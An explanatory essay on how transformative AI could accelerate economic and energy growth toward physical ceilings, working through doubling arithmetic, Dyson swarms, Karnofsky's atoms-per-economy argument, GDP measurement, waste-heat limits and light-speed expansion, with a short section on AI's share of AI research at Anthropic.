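# Transformative AI and how soon growth could reach physical limits

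## The physical ceilings and the arithmetic of reaching them

Economic growth uses energy and matter, and the supply of both is finite. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that world energy use grew by an average of 2.1 per cent a year between 1964 and 2024. If it kept growing at about that rate, it would match the entire output of the Sun in roughly 1,500 years. That limit is too distant to matter for ordinary economic planning, but artificial intelligence could bring it to within a few centuries, or a few decades, if it sped up economic growth enough.

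The AI that might do so is called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, here mainly by automating most human work. It could speed up growth because labour is the one input a modern economy cannot produce more of at will. A firm that wants to expand can buy machines, but people have to run them, and the population grows slowly. If machines did that work too, an economy could turn its output into more workers as well as more machines, and it would grow about as fast as the combined stock could reproduce itself. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that people who reason this way often arrive at growth in world output of over 30 per cent a year. That is about ten times the recent rate.

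### Why the growth rate matters more than the ceiling

Suppose that energy use today is D and that it grows at a constant rate r, so that after t years it stands at D × e^(rt). It meets a ceiling C when those two quantities are equal. Solving for the time gives

t = k / r, where k = ln(C / D)

and ln is the natural logarithm. The number k measures how far away the ceiling is, and r how fast the economy approaches it. Dividing k by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) turns it into a count of doublings, which is easier to picture.

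At a constant growth rate, the time needed to reach a ceiling rises only with the logarithm of the ceiling's height. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million, so a ceiling a million times higher is only twenty doublings further away. At 2 per cent growth a year, each doubling takes 35 years, so the extra twenty take about 700. At one doubling a year, they take 20 years. The time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so doubling the rate halves the time.

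The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of incoming sunlight back into space. The physicist Tom Murphy points out on his blog, Do the Math, that capturing this light as well would require surrounding the planet with solar panels in orbit, yet would allow only 16 more years of growth in energy use at 2.3 per cent a year. For the same reason, an error of a factor of two in any of the ceilings below shifts the date of reaching it by only one doubling time, so rough values are enough.

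### The ceilings in order

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, up 1.7 per cent on the year before, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, and 600 exajoules spread over a year is 19 terawatts (a terawatt is 10¹² watts). Nachtrieb and Smith start from 633 exajoules, or 20 terawatts. The calculations below also start from 20 terawatts, as a round number.

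**Sunlight reaching the Earth.** Each square metre facing the Sun at the Earth's distance receives 1,361 watts (International Astronomical Union, *IAU 2015 Resolution B3 on Recommended Nominal Conversion Constants*, 2015). The whole disc of the Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts, or 8,700 times present use, so k is 9.1 and the ceiling is 13 doublings away. The usable amount is smaller. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) allows for a 3,000-fold increase from solar power on Earth, which is about one and a half fewer doublings. Fusion reactors could in principle supply more energy than sunlight does, but their waste heat would warm the planet's surface.

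**The Sun's whole output.** The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth intercepts about one part in two billion. The Sun's output is 19 trillion times present human energy use, so k is 30.6 and reaching it would take 44 doublings.

The modern idea that a civilization might use all its star's light goes back to the physicist Freeman Dyson's *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960). Such a civilization would have to shed the same energy as heat, so Dyson proposed that astronomers look for dark objects glowing in the infrared, at a wavelength of around 10 microns. To show that the idea was not absurd, he worked through the case of the solar system and described a shell of matter revolving around the Sun, adding that he was not predicting this for humanity. Nachtrieb and Smith point out that a rigid shell would be mechanically impossible and unstable. The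 version that engineers take seriously is a Dyson swarm, made up of many separate collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light.

**The matter of the solar system.** Dyson said that matter and energy ultimately limit expansion, and took the mass of Jupiter, 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, as the amount of matter within reach. Spread over a sphere around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, it would form a layer two to three metres thick. He estimated that taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years.

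The energy needed to dismantle Jupiter was modest for Dyson because he had in mind an expansion by a factor of 10¹² over 3,000 years, at 1 per cent a year. In an economy that doubled every year, dismantling Jupiter would be by far the slowest step, since no growth rate shortens it while the Sun is the only source of power. But Jupiter takes more energy to dismantle than any other planet, and a swarm built only to collect light needs much less material. Murphy's Do the Math estimates that a structure 4 millimetres thick, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, would take about one Earth's worth of matter. If the collectors are thin, energy looks like a tighter limit than matter.

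**Computation per joule.** An economy can also get more out of each unit of energy. Over the past 75 years, world energy demand grew six-fold and the world economy 14-fold, according to the Energy Institute, so counting only doublings in energy understates how much output could grow. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues put today's chips at about 10¹³ operations per joule and the ceiling for ordinary computing near 3 × 10¹⁹. They derive the ceiling from the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release. The gap is a factor of three million, or between 21 and 22 doublings. Adding these to the 44 doublings in energy gives about 66 for an economy whose main product was computation. They note that reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further.

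**The speed of light** limits how fast energy use can grow beyond the Sun's output. Further energy would have to come from other stars, which nothing can reach faster than 300,000 kilometres a second. The volume within reach therefore grows at most with the cube of time, and steady exponential growth eventually outpaces that.

### Kardashev's scale

Astronomers describe some of these levels using a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 as a guide to what kinds of civilization a search for extraterrestrial signals might detect. In his original definitions, a Type I civilization was near the Earth's level at the time, using 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II could harness the energy of its own star, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III had energy on the scale of its galaxy, 4 × 10³⁷ watts (quoted in Ćirković 2016).

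Later writers redefined Type I, which now commonly means a civilization that commands the energy of its whole planet, so people can say humanity has not yet reached it. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested in 1973 that 10¹⁶ watts should count as Type 1.0, with each further factor of ten adding 0.1. Ćirković places humanity at 0.72 on Sagan's scale in 2012, and 20 terawatts corresponds to 0.73.

Kardashev calculated that a civilization whose energy use grew at 1 per cent a year would go from Type I to Type II in 3,200 years. The formula gives about the same figure, since the ratio is 10¹⁴, k is 32.2, and dividing by 0.01 gives 3,220. At the same rate, the civilization would reach Type III only about 2,500 years later. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so the light-speed ceiling rules out sustaining even 1 per cent growth for that long.

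### Forty-four doublings

The table applies the formula to the two energy ceilings, starting from 20 terawatts and using four growth rates. The first is close to the historical rate. The second is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, as given by Nachtrieb and Smith. The other two represent economies in which machines build more machines.

| Growth in energy use | Time per doubling | Sunlight reaching the Earth (13 doublings) | The Sun's whole output (44 doublings) |
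|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent a year | 35 years | 450 years | 1,530 years |
| 15 per cent a year | 4.6 years | 60 years | 204 years |
| One doubling a year | 1 year | 13 years | 44 years |
| One doubling a month | 1 month | 13 months | 3 years 8 months |

In exponential growth, most of the increase comes at the very end. An economy that doubled every year would still be using less than a thousandth of the Sun's output after 34 years, ten years before it used all of it.

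The table's weakest assumption is that the growth rate never changes. Of the 44 doublings, 31 come after energy use has passed the sunlight that falls on the Earth, so nearly all of that growth would have to happen in space, with industries that do not exist yet. There is no particular reason to expect a growth rate achieved on Earth to continue there. If the first 13 doublings took a year each and the other 31 took ten years each, reaching the Sun's output would take 323 years instead of 44. That is still much shorter than 1,500 years, but any conclusion that depended on getting there within a lifetime would no longer hold.

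Whether fast doublings are possible at all is an engineering question. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, finds it quite plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly once they had automated AI research. It is much less sure that large numbers of very capable AIs would then build Dyson swarms or near-light-speed spacecraft within a few years. That depends on how hard each technology is to develop, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate.

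### Why the length of the climb matters

Much of the interest in these numbers comes from longtermism, the view that the far future should count heavily in choices made today. Its main argument is that if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now. If their lives matter as much as ours, actions that affect how the whole future goes could matter more than almost anything else.

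The physical ceilings limit how much good a longtermist could do by speeding up growth. A slightly higher growth rate would compound into a vast difference in output if growth could continue for a million years. But if output plateaus within a few centuries, getting there a year early is worth about one extra year at the plateau, while a catastrophe on the way up could eliminate all the years that would have followed.

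### How much of the work AI does now

As of September 2026, AI does a large share of the work of AI research under human supervision. The best figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and cover only its own staff and systems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on over 90 per cent of the work, but it does not work fully on its own in any measured area. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude examined how staff carried out a sample of tasks and a separate Claude model rated how automated each one was, so the ratings are not independent. They also do not measure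 speed. If the tasks that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (arithmetic, treating the 26 per cent as a share of working time). The tasks on which Claude collaborates have presumably sped up too, but people still have to check the results, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June. These figures do not show that AI has doubled the pace of AI development and kept it there. Anthropic's index also covers only research and engineering on AI models, while the doublings in the table would have to come from mines, factories and power plants.

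## Two per cent growth for 8,200 years

The limits discussed so far apply to energy and matter. Economists usually use "growth" to mean growth in output, which isn't measured in joules or kilograms, and it is less obvious what would stop it. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky looked for a limit by comparing how large the economy would become if it kept growing at its current rate with the number of atoms in the galaxy.

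### The calculation

Karnofsky assumes growth of 2 per cent a year, after inflation, which is about how fast the richest economies grow. World growth is a little higher because it includes poorer countries catching up. After 8,200 years at 2 per cent, the economy has grown by a factor of

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

For the number of atoms, he takes the highest estimate of the Milky Way's mass that he found on Wikipedia, 4.5 trillion times the mass of the Sun. The Sun's mass is 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms and a hydrogen atom's is 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms, so the galaxy contains at most 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, which he rounds up to 10⁷⁰. Hydrogen atoms are the lightest, so treating all the mass as hydrogen overstates the count. The count excludes other galaxies because a spacecraft could not reach them in 8,200 years, even at the speed of light. It could not reach most of the Milky Way either, so the figure is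 generous. Dividing 3 × 10⁷⁰ by 10⁷⁰ gives about three of today's world economies per atom.

As with the energy ceilings, rough inputs are good enough, because a thousand times as many atoms would allow only another 350 years of growth at 2 per cent. World output has grown by 2.68 per cent a year since 1820, according to Noah Smith's *How long can we sustain economic growth?* (2024). At that rate, the expansion that takes 8,200 years at 2 per cent would take about 6,100 years.

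Karnofsky adapted the idea from the economist Robin Hanson, who published his version, *Limits To Growth*, on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2009. Hanson estimated that the world economy doubles every 15 years and extended that growth for 10,000 years, which gives 667 doublings, or a factor of 10²⁰⁰. Starting from ten billion people and spreading the result over 10⁷⁰ atoms, he found that each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Much slower growth would reach the same limits later. An economy that doubled only once a century would grow by a factor of 10³⁰¹⁰ in a million years.

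### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

Karnofsky concludes that growth at today's rate is a brief phase. It has lasted a couple of centuries, and 8,200 more years would still be less time than people have been farming. He sees three ways for it to end. Growth could slow and stop (stagnation), or it could speed up until the economy runs into its limits (explosion). The third possibility is a catastrophe that cuts civilization down so far that it never again reaches today's level of growth, with human extinction as the extreme case.

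The calculation does not help to choose between them. It gives only the longest time that 2 per cent growth could last, so it is consistent with growth stopping next year or in 8,000 years. It also does not rule out an explosion, because the same number of atoms would allow up to about 250 years of doubling every year, or 20 years of doubling every month. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, accepts that physical limits must stop growth eventually but calls it "very unlikely" that they would block an AI-driven explosion this century, because the economy is so far below them.

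Karnofsky does think explosion more likely than stagnation, but for a separate reason, which is that growth has accelerated over the long run. In the estimates of past world output that the economist Brad DeLong compiled, the growth rate rises roughly in line with the size of the economy, according to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*. If Y is output and the growth rate is aY, where a is a constant, then

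dY/dt = aY², which gives Y = 1 / (a(T − t)).

This curve goes to infinity at a finite date T, which an exponential curve never does. Karnofsky cites work by David Roodman, who fitted a more careful curve to the historical data and projected infinite output this century. No real economy can produce infinite output, so Karnofsky takes the result to mean the fastest growth possible until the economy reaches a physical limit.

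### Value without more matter

Many readers of the essay were not persuaded by its argument about atoms. An economy produces things that people value, and they may come to value the same quantity of matter much more. Smith makes a related point about growth in general, that it often means using fewer resources than before. The economist Bryan Caplan had put the objection to Hanson on Econlib (2009), writing that "Economics is about value, not matter." He argued that once virtual reality is good enough, everyone could preside over a simulated utopia, and he saw no reason why growth inside the simulations should ever end.

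Hanson responded by asking how much a living standard 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence would have to be worth to someone. Suppose a person living at subsistence, whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income, can choose between a guaranteed twentyfold rise, to the world average, and a roll of 69 ten-sided dice that pays 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence if every die comes up 1. The person should roll the dice, because the square root of 10¹⁴⁰ is 10⁷⁰ and a 1-in-10⁶⁹ chance of that is worth about 10, while the guaranteed rise is worth about 4.5. Hanson could not think of any experience for which people would really accept such odds.

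Caplan replied on Econlib by imagining a universe containing one person and a superb virtual reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks happens. He asked why that standard of living should not be called infinitely higher than ours. Hanson again appealed to willingness to pay. If someone would not give up half his income for an arbitrarily small chance of having such a machine, then having it is not worth infinitely more to him than ordinary life. One of Caplan's commenters, Jordan Amdahl, raised an objection that does not involve gambles. People satisfy their most important wishes first, so each further wish adds less than the one before, and the total may approach a finite sum even if the machine grants infinitely many.

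In a follow-up for unconvinced readers, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky grants that several world economies per atom are conceivable. World output is a little under 10¹⁴ dollars a year, so a single experience that sold for 10⁸⁵ dollars would be enough, and it would need only the 10²⁸ or so atoms in one human body. But the buyer would have to value it at 10⁷¹ times the world's current annual output. A risk-neutral person who valued their own life at no more than a year of world output would accept almost certain death for a 1-in-10⁷¹ chance of having the experience. If one such person for every atom in the galaxy took the gamble, they would probably all die.

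He then tries to reach the figure with pleasures people already know. Suppose the best second of your life was worth a year of world output, which is absurdly generous, and that as many people as there are atoms in the galaxy each had a year made up of such seconds. At two per cent growth, the economy would overtake their total value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gets 9,150, but he puts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better to match the economy's output.

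This argument works well against the everyday form of the objection, that films, medicines and software keep improving without using more matter. Those improvements would have to add up to something no human has come close to experiencing. The argument works less well against Caplan's form. Hanson allows that someone might design creatures capable of such experiences. Karnofsky says he never meant to offer a mathematical proof, and he admits that the assumption about risk is shaky.

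Karnofsky's best point, which does not depend on the gamble, is that a civilization able to produce experiences of such value would presumably have worked out what makes an experience valuable and how to arrange matter to get the most of it. He expects it to use that knowledge quickly and end up near the maximum, whatever that is. Growth of two per cent a year for thousands of years would be a strange result. Discoveries could conceivably arrive at just the right pace to keep the rate steady, but the only evidence for that is a trend a couple of hundred years old.

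### Counting bits instead of atoms

Some commenters on Karnofsky's essay thought atoms were the wrong thing to count. A radio broadcast of an opera reaches its listeners without using up any atoms, and an advanced economy might consist largely of information. Physics limits that too. The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a region of a given size and mass can contain:

bits ≤ 2.6 × 10⁴³ × mass in kilograms × radius in metres.

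This comes to about 10⁷⁵ bits for the Earth, or 10²⁵ for each of its atoms. The commenters put the galaxy's limit at 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits. Even if today's economy used a single bit, 2 per cent annual growth in information would reach the Earth's limit in about 8,700 years and the galaxy's in about 12,400. Counting bits instead of atoms raises the galaxy's limit by a factor of more than 10³⁶ and adds about 4,200 years.

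That is a better calculation, since nobody can get round it by storing more on each atom, but it still assumes that value grows no faster than the number of bits. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out in 2009 that the bound limits how many distinguishable states a region can be in, but not how valuable any of them is. A memory of N bits has 2ᴺ possible states. If value could grow with the number of states, 2 per cent growth could continue for roughly 10¹⁰⁸ years, and the limit would not matter in practice.

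Anyone who has bought a computer would naturally doubt that value works like that. Adding one bit of memory doubles the number of states the computer can be in, but nobody would pay twice the price for it. Ten times the memory lets the computer do about ten times as much.

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that value has an upper limit in any case, because the beings who value things are physical and a finite brain can distinguish only finitely many outcomes. That limit could be far too high to matter within 8,200 years, so their economic estimates are more useful here. They imagine turning the galaxy's entire mass into 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, each producing a googol (10¹⁰⁰) dollars' worth of value a year. Starting from what humanity could invest today, growth of 0.3 per cent a year would reach the resulting total after 100,000 years.

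### What growth measures

All of this treats growth as an increase in value. The growth that statisticians report is growth in real GDP, the output of goods and services after allowing for inflation, and that can behave very differently. Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, sets out why. Leaving saving, government and trade aside, the growth rate of real GDP is an average of the growth rates of the quantities of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each:

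g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ,

where gᵢ is the growth rate of good i and σᵢ is its share of spending. If everyone had the same tastes and divided their budget in the same proportions however rich they were, more GDP would always mean that people were better off. In fact people spend a smaller share on food as they get richer, and then the link can break.

Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, gives the example of an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1 per cent a year. People still have all the food they would have had, plus music. But once they spend 40 per cent of their money on quartets, GDP growth has fallen to 3.4 per cent, and it heads towards 1 per cent as people get their fill of food. If the quartets later disappear, GDP falls and ends up lower than if they had never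 been invented, even though the economy produces exactly the same food.

The formula can also yield growth without any physical expansion. Suppose that a new good comes into fashion every 116 years. Its quantity rises tenfold while people spend most of their money on it, and production dwindles only once they spend almost nothing on it, so the formula counts nearly all of the rise and very little of the decline. Measured GDP grows almost tenfold every 116 years, which is close to 2 per cent a year, and could do so for 8,200 years without using one extra atom. Karnofsky excludes such cases by assumption. He means 2 per cent more each year of whatever is valuable about today's output, which he calls "really real growth". The atoms argument applies to that quantity and sets no limit on the official statistic.

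A limit on energy use does not directly limit GDP either. Suppose energy use has stopped rising. Energy-intensive goods account for 10 per cent of spending and no longer grow, while everything else grows by 2 per cent a year because people find ways to get more out of each joule. GDP then grows by 1.8 per cent a year. If energy-intensive goods keep their 10 per cent share, this growth can continue for as long as people keep finding such improvements. If people cannot do without these goods and nothing can replace them, their price rises until they take up nearly all spending, and GDP growth falls towards zero.

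Tom Murphy and Hanson disagreed about this. In the Do the Math post *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, Murphy describes telling an economics professor over dinner that economic growth cannot continue indefinitely. Hanson replied, according to a summary on the blog Expected Optimism, that output can keep growing while one input stays constant, provided that some other input keeps growing. He also expects growth to end, but because of "diminishing returns to everything", not just energy. Estimating the GDP ceiling requires a guess about how energy use and GDP will be related in future. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) extrapolates the past relationship, finds that growth would reach the limit within a few generations, and lists the extrapolation among its main uncertainties.

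GDP growth can also differ widely from growth in welfare. In Trammell's example, people can get only so much satisfaction from food, so an economy that produced only food could grow by 5 per cent a year and leave them hardly better off. An economy that kept inventing new goods could make people much better off while its GDP grew slowly. For the same reason, he thinks self-replicating robots could transform the world without a matching jump in GDP. He considers full automation probable, but sees about a 50 per cent chance that GDP growth never exceeds ten times today's rate. To measure how fast humanity is using up the resources within its reach, he recommends tracking energy use.

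### Has growth already peaked?

The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks the acceleration may be over. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, he notes that growth rates have been declining for decades. The world economy grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s, by about 3 per cent a year in the 2010s, and by an average of 2.65 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022. He adds that economists' long-range projections generally show the decline continuing.

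The economy has doubled about three times since 1960, and its growth has slowed. On DeLong's estimates, every earlier run of three doublings ended with growth clearly faster than at the start. The three doublings before the Industrial Revolution took from about 600 BC to 1715. The recent decline is therefore unprecedented when measured in doublings, although a slowdown of a few decades would not be remarkable on its own. Fitting a single curve to the data suggests an explosion, but growth appears to have peaked if one looks at the end of the series. Vinding regards this as weak evidence, which seems right because it is only one episode.

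Vinding adds that computers have outperformed people at arithmetic since about 1950, and at more and more tasks since, while economic growth has slowed. If human thinking were the main bottleneck, growth should have been speeding up. The usual answer is that people still have to do the tasks that aren't automated, so most of the acceleration would come only when machines could do nearly all tasks. Vinding expects other bottlenecks to remain even then, especially in making hardware and supplying energy.

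Physical ceilings are a poor explanation for the slowdown so far. If output Y followed an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling C, its growth rate would be r(1 − Y/C), where r is the rate when Y is far below C. That rate hardly changes until Y is a sizeable fraction of C. Humanity uses only about 1/8,700 as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. Some technologies are much closer to their own limits. Electric motors and power lines already work at around 90 per cent efficiency, so they have little left to gain.

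Slower population growth explains much of the decline, though output per person in the richest countries has also been growing more slowly. According to Smith, the growth economist Chad Jones expects slower population growth to hold back economic growth in the long run too, because fewer people means fewer researchers. Jones thinks only AI scientists could prevent this. If he is right about the cause, the trend since the 1960s is a poor guide to an economy in which machines can do research.

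## Energy demand growing at fifteen per cent a year

AI systems that do research run in data centres, whose electricity use has been growing roughly ten times as fast as world energy use. Robert Nachtrieb of the MIT Sloan School of Business and Steven Smith of Blue Origin, a rocket company, calculate what would happen if all energy demand grew at the data centres' pace, which they put at 15 per cent a year. They call solar collection in space "the obvious next step" if AI's demand keeps growing. Blue Origin could benefit from that conclusion, but the arithmetic behind it is short and easy to check.

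### Five ceilings

They apply the formula t = k/r to five ceilings, starting from today's energy use of 633 exajoules a year. The first ceiling is the energy in Earth's fuel, nearly all of which is in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that commercial fusion reactors could use if they were built. Each cubic metre of seawater contains 33 grams of it. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release about 1.6 × 10¹³ exajoules, more than twenty million times the energy in all the coal, oil, gas and uranium. That would last 25 billion years at today's rate of use.

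A stock of fuel runs out when everything people have burned so far adds up to the whole stock. If R is the stock and D is today's yearly use, growth at rate r exhausts it after

t = (1/r) × ln(rR/D + 1).

At 15 per cent, the 25-billion-year supply lasts 147 years.

| Ceiling | k | Time at 1 per cent | Time at 3 per cent | Time at 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fuel on Earth, including deuterium | 19.3 to 22.0 | 1,930 years | 680 years | 147 years |
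| Waste heat brings the surface to boiling point | 10.0 | 1,000 years | 333 years | 67 years |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 9.1 | 910 years | 303 years | 61 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 3,060 years | 1,020 years | 204 years |
| Expansion at the speed of light | 43.6 to 35.5 | 4,360 years | 1,340 years | 237 years |

For fuel and light speed, k depends on the growth rate. The first value in each range is for 1 per cent growth and the second is for 15 per cent.

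### Why energy use heats the planet

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it passes through a car engine or a computer chip, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. According to the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of a warm surface radiates σT⁴ watts, where T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Averaged over its whole surface, the Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. If human energy use releases another q watts per square metre, the temperature settles where

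σT⁴ = 238 + q.

When q is zero, T is 255 K, or −18 °C. Earth's surface actually averages about 288 K because greenhouse gases absorb much of the outgoing radiation and send some of it back down.

Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that waste heat, q, is now only 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with the 2.7 watts per square metre that human greenhouse gases add. Waste heat therefore contributes almost nothing to present global warming.

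Warming the Earth by one degree would take 1.9 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 95 times what humanity uses now. A small rise in T increases the radiation by 4σT³ per degree, which is 3.8 watts per square metre at 255 K, and multiplying by the Earth's surface area gives the total. The natural logarithm of 95 is 4.55, so energy use would reach that level in about 228 years at 2 per cent growth, in the 2250s. At 15 per cent it would take 30 years, until 2056. The German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner made the same estimate in 1975 and got 2.1 × 10¹⁵ watts. These figures leave out feedbacks. For instance, warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, so the true warming would probably be larger and the dates earlier.

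### From one degree to boiling

Nachtrieb and Smith set their limit at 373 K, the boiling point of water, and call it the Kelvin limit. Reaching it would take about 22,000 times today's energy use. Their k is 10.0 only if the Earth starts at 255 K, so they have left out the greenhouse effect. If the Earth starts at 288 K and greenhouse gases keep holding back the same fraction of the heat, k falls to 9.3 and the time to reach the limit falls from 67 years to 62.

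Tom Murphy had already done this calculation for ordinary growth in *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment in Nature Physics. He allows for greenhouse gases by adding 33 degrees to the calculated temperature. At 2.3 per cent growth a year, he calculates that the Earth's surface would boil in just over 400 years. Nachtrieb and Smith's k gives 435 years at that rate, so the treatment of the greenhouse effect hardly matters. Murphy also extends the growth beyond the Earth. Energy use would reach the Sun's whole output after 1,300 years and that of every star in the Milky Way 1,100 years later, though he notes that the speed of light rules out the last step.

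Murphy, by contrast, uses these numbers to argue that growth in energy use cannot go on. He picked 2.3 per cent because it makes energy use grow tenfold every century. When he first published the exercise, in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), on Do the Math, he called its assumptions "deeply flawed" and said that this was the point. In *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, for Scientific American, he expected the growth to end within a century or two at the latest. Nachtrieb and Smith take similar calculations as a reason for civilization to start planning its expansion into space.

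Boiling is also an odd place to draw the line. As *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, points out, 67 years is an upper bound, since people could not live on the Earth long before its surface reached 373 K. Balbi and Lingam use two lower thresholds. One is a rise of 6 degrees, which might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide, according to models that allow for species depending on each other. The other is a rise of 42 degrees, at which a planet may start losing its water to space. In their model the warming is

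ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + q/238)^(1/4) − 1],

with T₀ at 288 K. The first threshold then corresponds to about 500 times today's energy use and the second to about 4,400 times. At 2 per cent growth they are roughly 310 and 420 years away, and at 15 per cent 42 and 56 years. Balbi and Lingam themselves consider growth of 1 to 3 per cent, beginning around 1800, and conclude that even 1 per cent would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start.

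Solar power heats the planet less than fusion does, because most of the light that a panel absorbs would have warmed the Earth anyway. Only the light that would otherwise have bounced back into space adds heat. In the best case Balbi and Lingam consider, with perfectly black panels that turn all the light into useful power, each watt of power adds 0.3 watts of heat. But using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would still make the planet too hot to live on. It would mean covering the whole planet with such panels, and by their formula a perfectly black Earth would be 27 degrees warmer. They cite research suggesting that 12 degrees of warming would make large parts of the world uninhabitable for mammals, including humans.

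Balbi and Lingam mention cooling the planet to offset waste heat, with reflective particles in the atmosphere, sunshades in space, or even a move to a wider orbit. But even if a sunshade blocked all sunlight, the Earth could radiate only 238 watts per square metre of human waste heat without getting warmer than it is now. That is about 6,000 times today's energy use, a level that growth of 15 per cent a year would reach in 58 years. Apart from cooling, they see three possible paths for a civilization whose energy use keeps growing. It could continue until it destroys itself, stop growing, or move its energy use off the planet.

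Waste heat would limit energy use on Earth long before the deuterium ran out. If energy use grew at 15 per cent a year, fusion reactors would release about 2.4 × 10¹² exajoules of heat in the year the deuterium ran out. To radiate that much, the Earth's surface would have to be at about 7,100 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun. If energy use instead stayed at the level that warms the planet by one degree, the same deuterium would last 260 million years.

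### When growth outruns light

Once a civilization uses all of the Sun's light, it has to reach other stars to keep growing. Suppose that stars fill the space around the Sun evenly, so that the energy available within a distance R is proportional to R³. For energy use to grow at a rate r, R has to grow at r/3, and the edge of the settled region has to move outwards at a speed of

dR/dt = rR/3.

The larger the region, the faster its edge must move. The required speed reaches the speed of light, c, when

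R = 3c/r.

This distance is 300 light years at 1 per cent growth, 100 at 3 per cent, and 20 at 15 per cent. Once R reaches it, R can grow by at most one light year a year. After another s years, energy use is (1 + rs/3)³ times what it was at that point, so it grows with the cube of time, and its growth rate has fallen to r/(1 + rs/3).

Growth would slow gradually after the switch, from 15 per cent a year to 7.5 per cent after 20 years and 1 per cent after 280 years. A thousandfold increase in energy use would take 180 years from the switch, compared with 46 years at a steady 15 per cent. Nachtrieb and Smith date the switch by assuming an average density of starlight, which gives the civilization about 130 times the Sun's output by the time it is 20 light years in radius. At 15 per cent growth, it would reach that level 237 years from now, only 33 years after it starts using the Sun's entire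 output.

McInnes described this boundary in 2002 and called it the "light cage". According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), he assumed 1 per cent growth from a sphere the size of the Earth and found that it would hit the cage after 8,000 years, at a radius of 300 light years. In his account, as *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) summarizes it, either society then collapses or people agree to hold their numbers steady. But the geometry only requires growth to slow to the cube of time, so the population could keep growing without a collapse.

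Real spacecraft would be slower than light, which matters more at high growth rates. The 2011 paper also includes a calculation for a more realistic speed, which shrinks the radius of McInnes's cage from 300 light years to 15. This reduction implies a speed of one twentieth that of light. At the same speed and 15 per cent growth, the cage would have a radius of one light year, but the nearest star is more than four light years away. Exponential growth would then end at roughly the Sun's output, so the fifth ceiling would allow no more growth than the fourth.

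### Where the 15 per cent comes from

Data centres used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith attribute all of this to AI, but data centres also run websites, company databases and everything else online. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) gives the figure, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), along with growth of 12 per cent a year over the previous five years. Nachtrieb and Smith's 15 per cent growth rate also covers all data centres, since they take it from a chart of total data centre capacity.

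A bigger problem is that the formula has all 633 exajoules of the world's energy use growing at 15 per cent from the first year. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 exajoules, which is a quarter of one per cent of that total. The rest is growing much more slowly. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that electricity demand rose by 3 per cent in 2025, about 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand, which therefore grew by about 1.3 per cent.

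Starting AI's demand from 1.5 exajoules instead of 633 lowers the starting point by a factor of more than 400, but it adds only ln(633/1.5), or about 6, to every k. At 15 per cent growth, this delays every time in the table's last column by only 40 years. Waste heat then boils the surface after 107 years instead of 67, and one degree of warming arrives in the mid-2090s instead of 2056.

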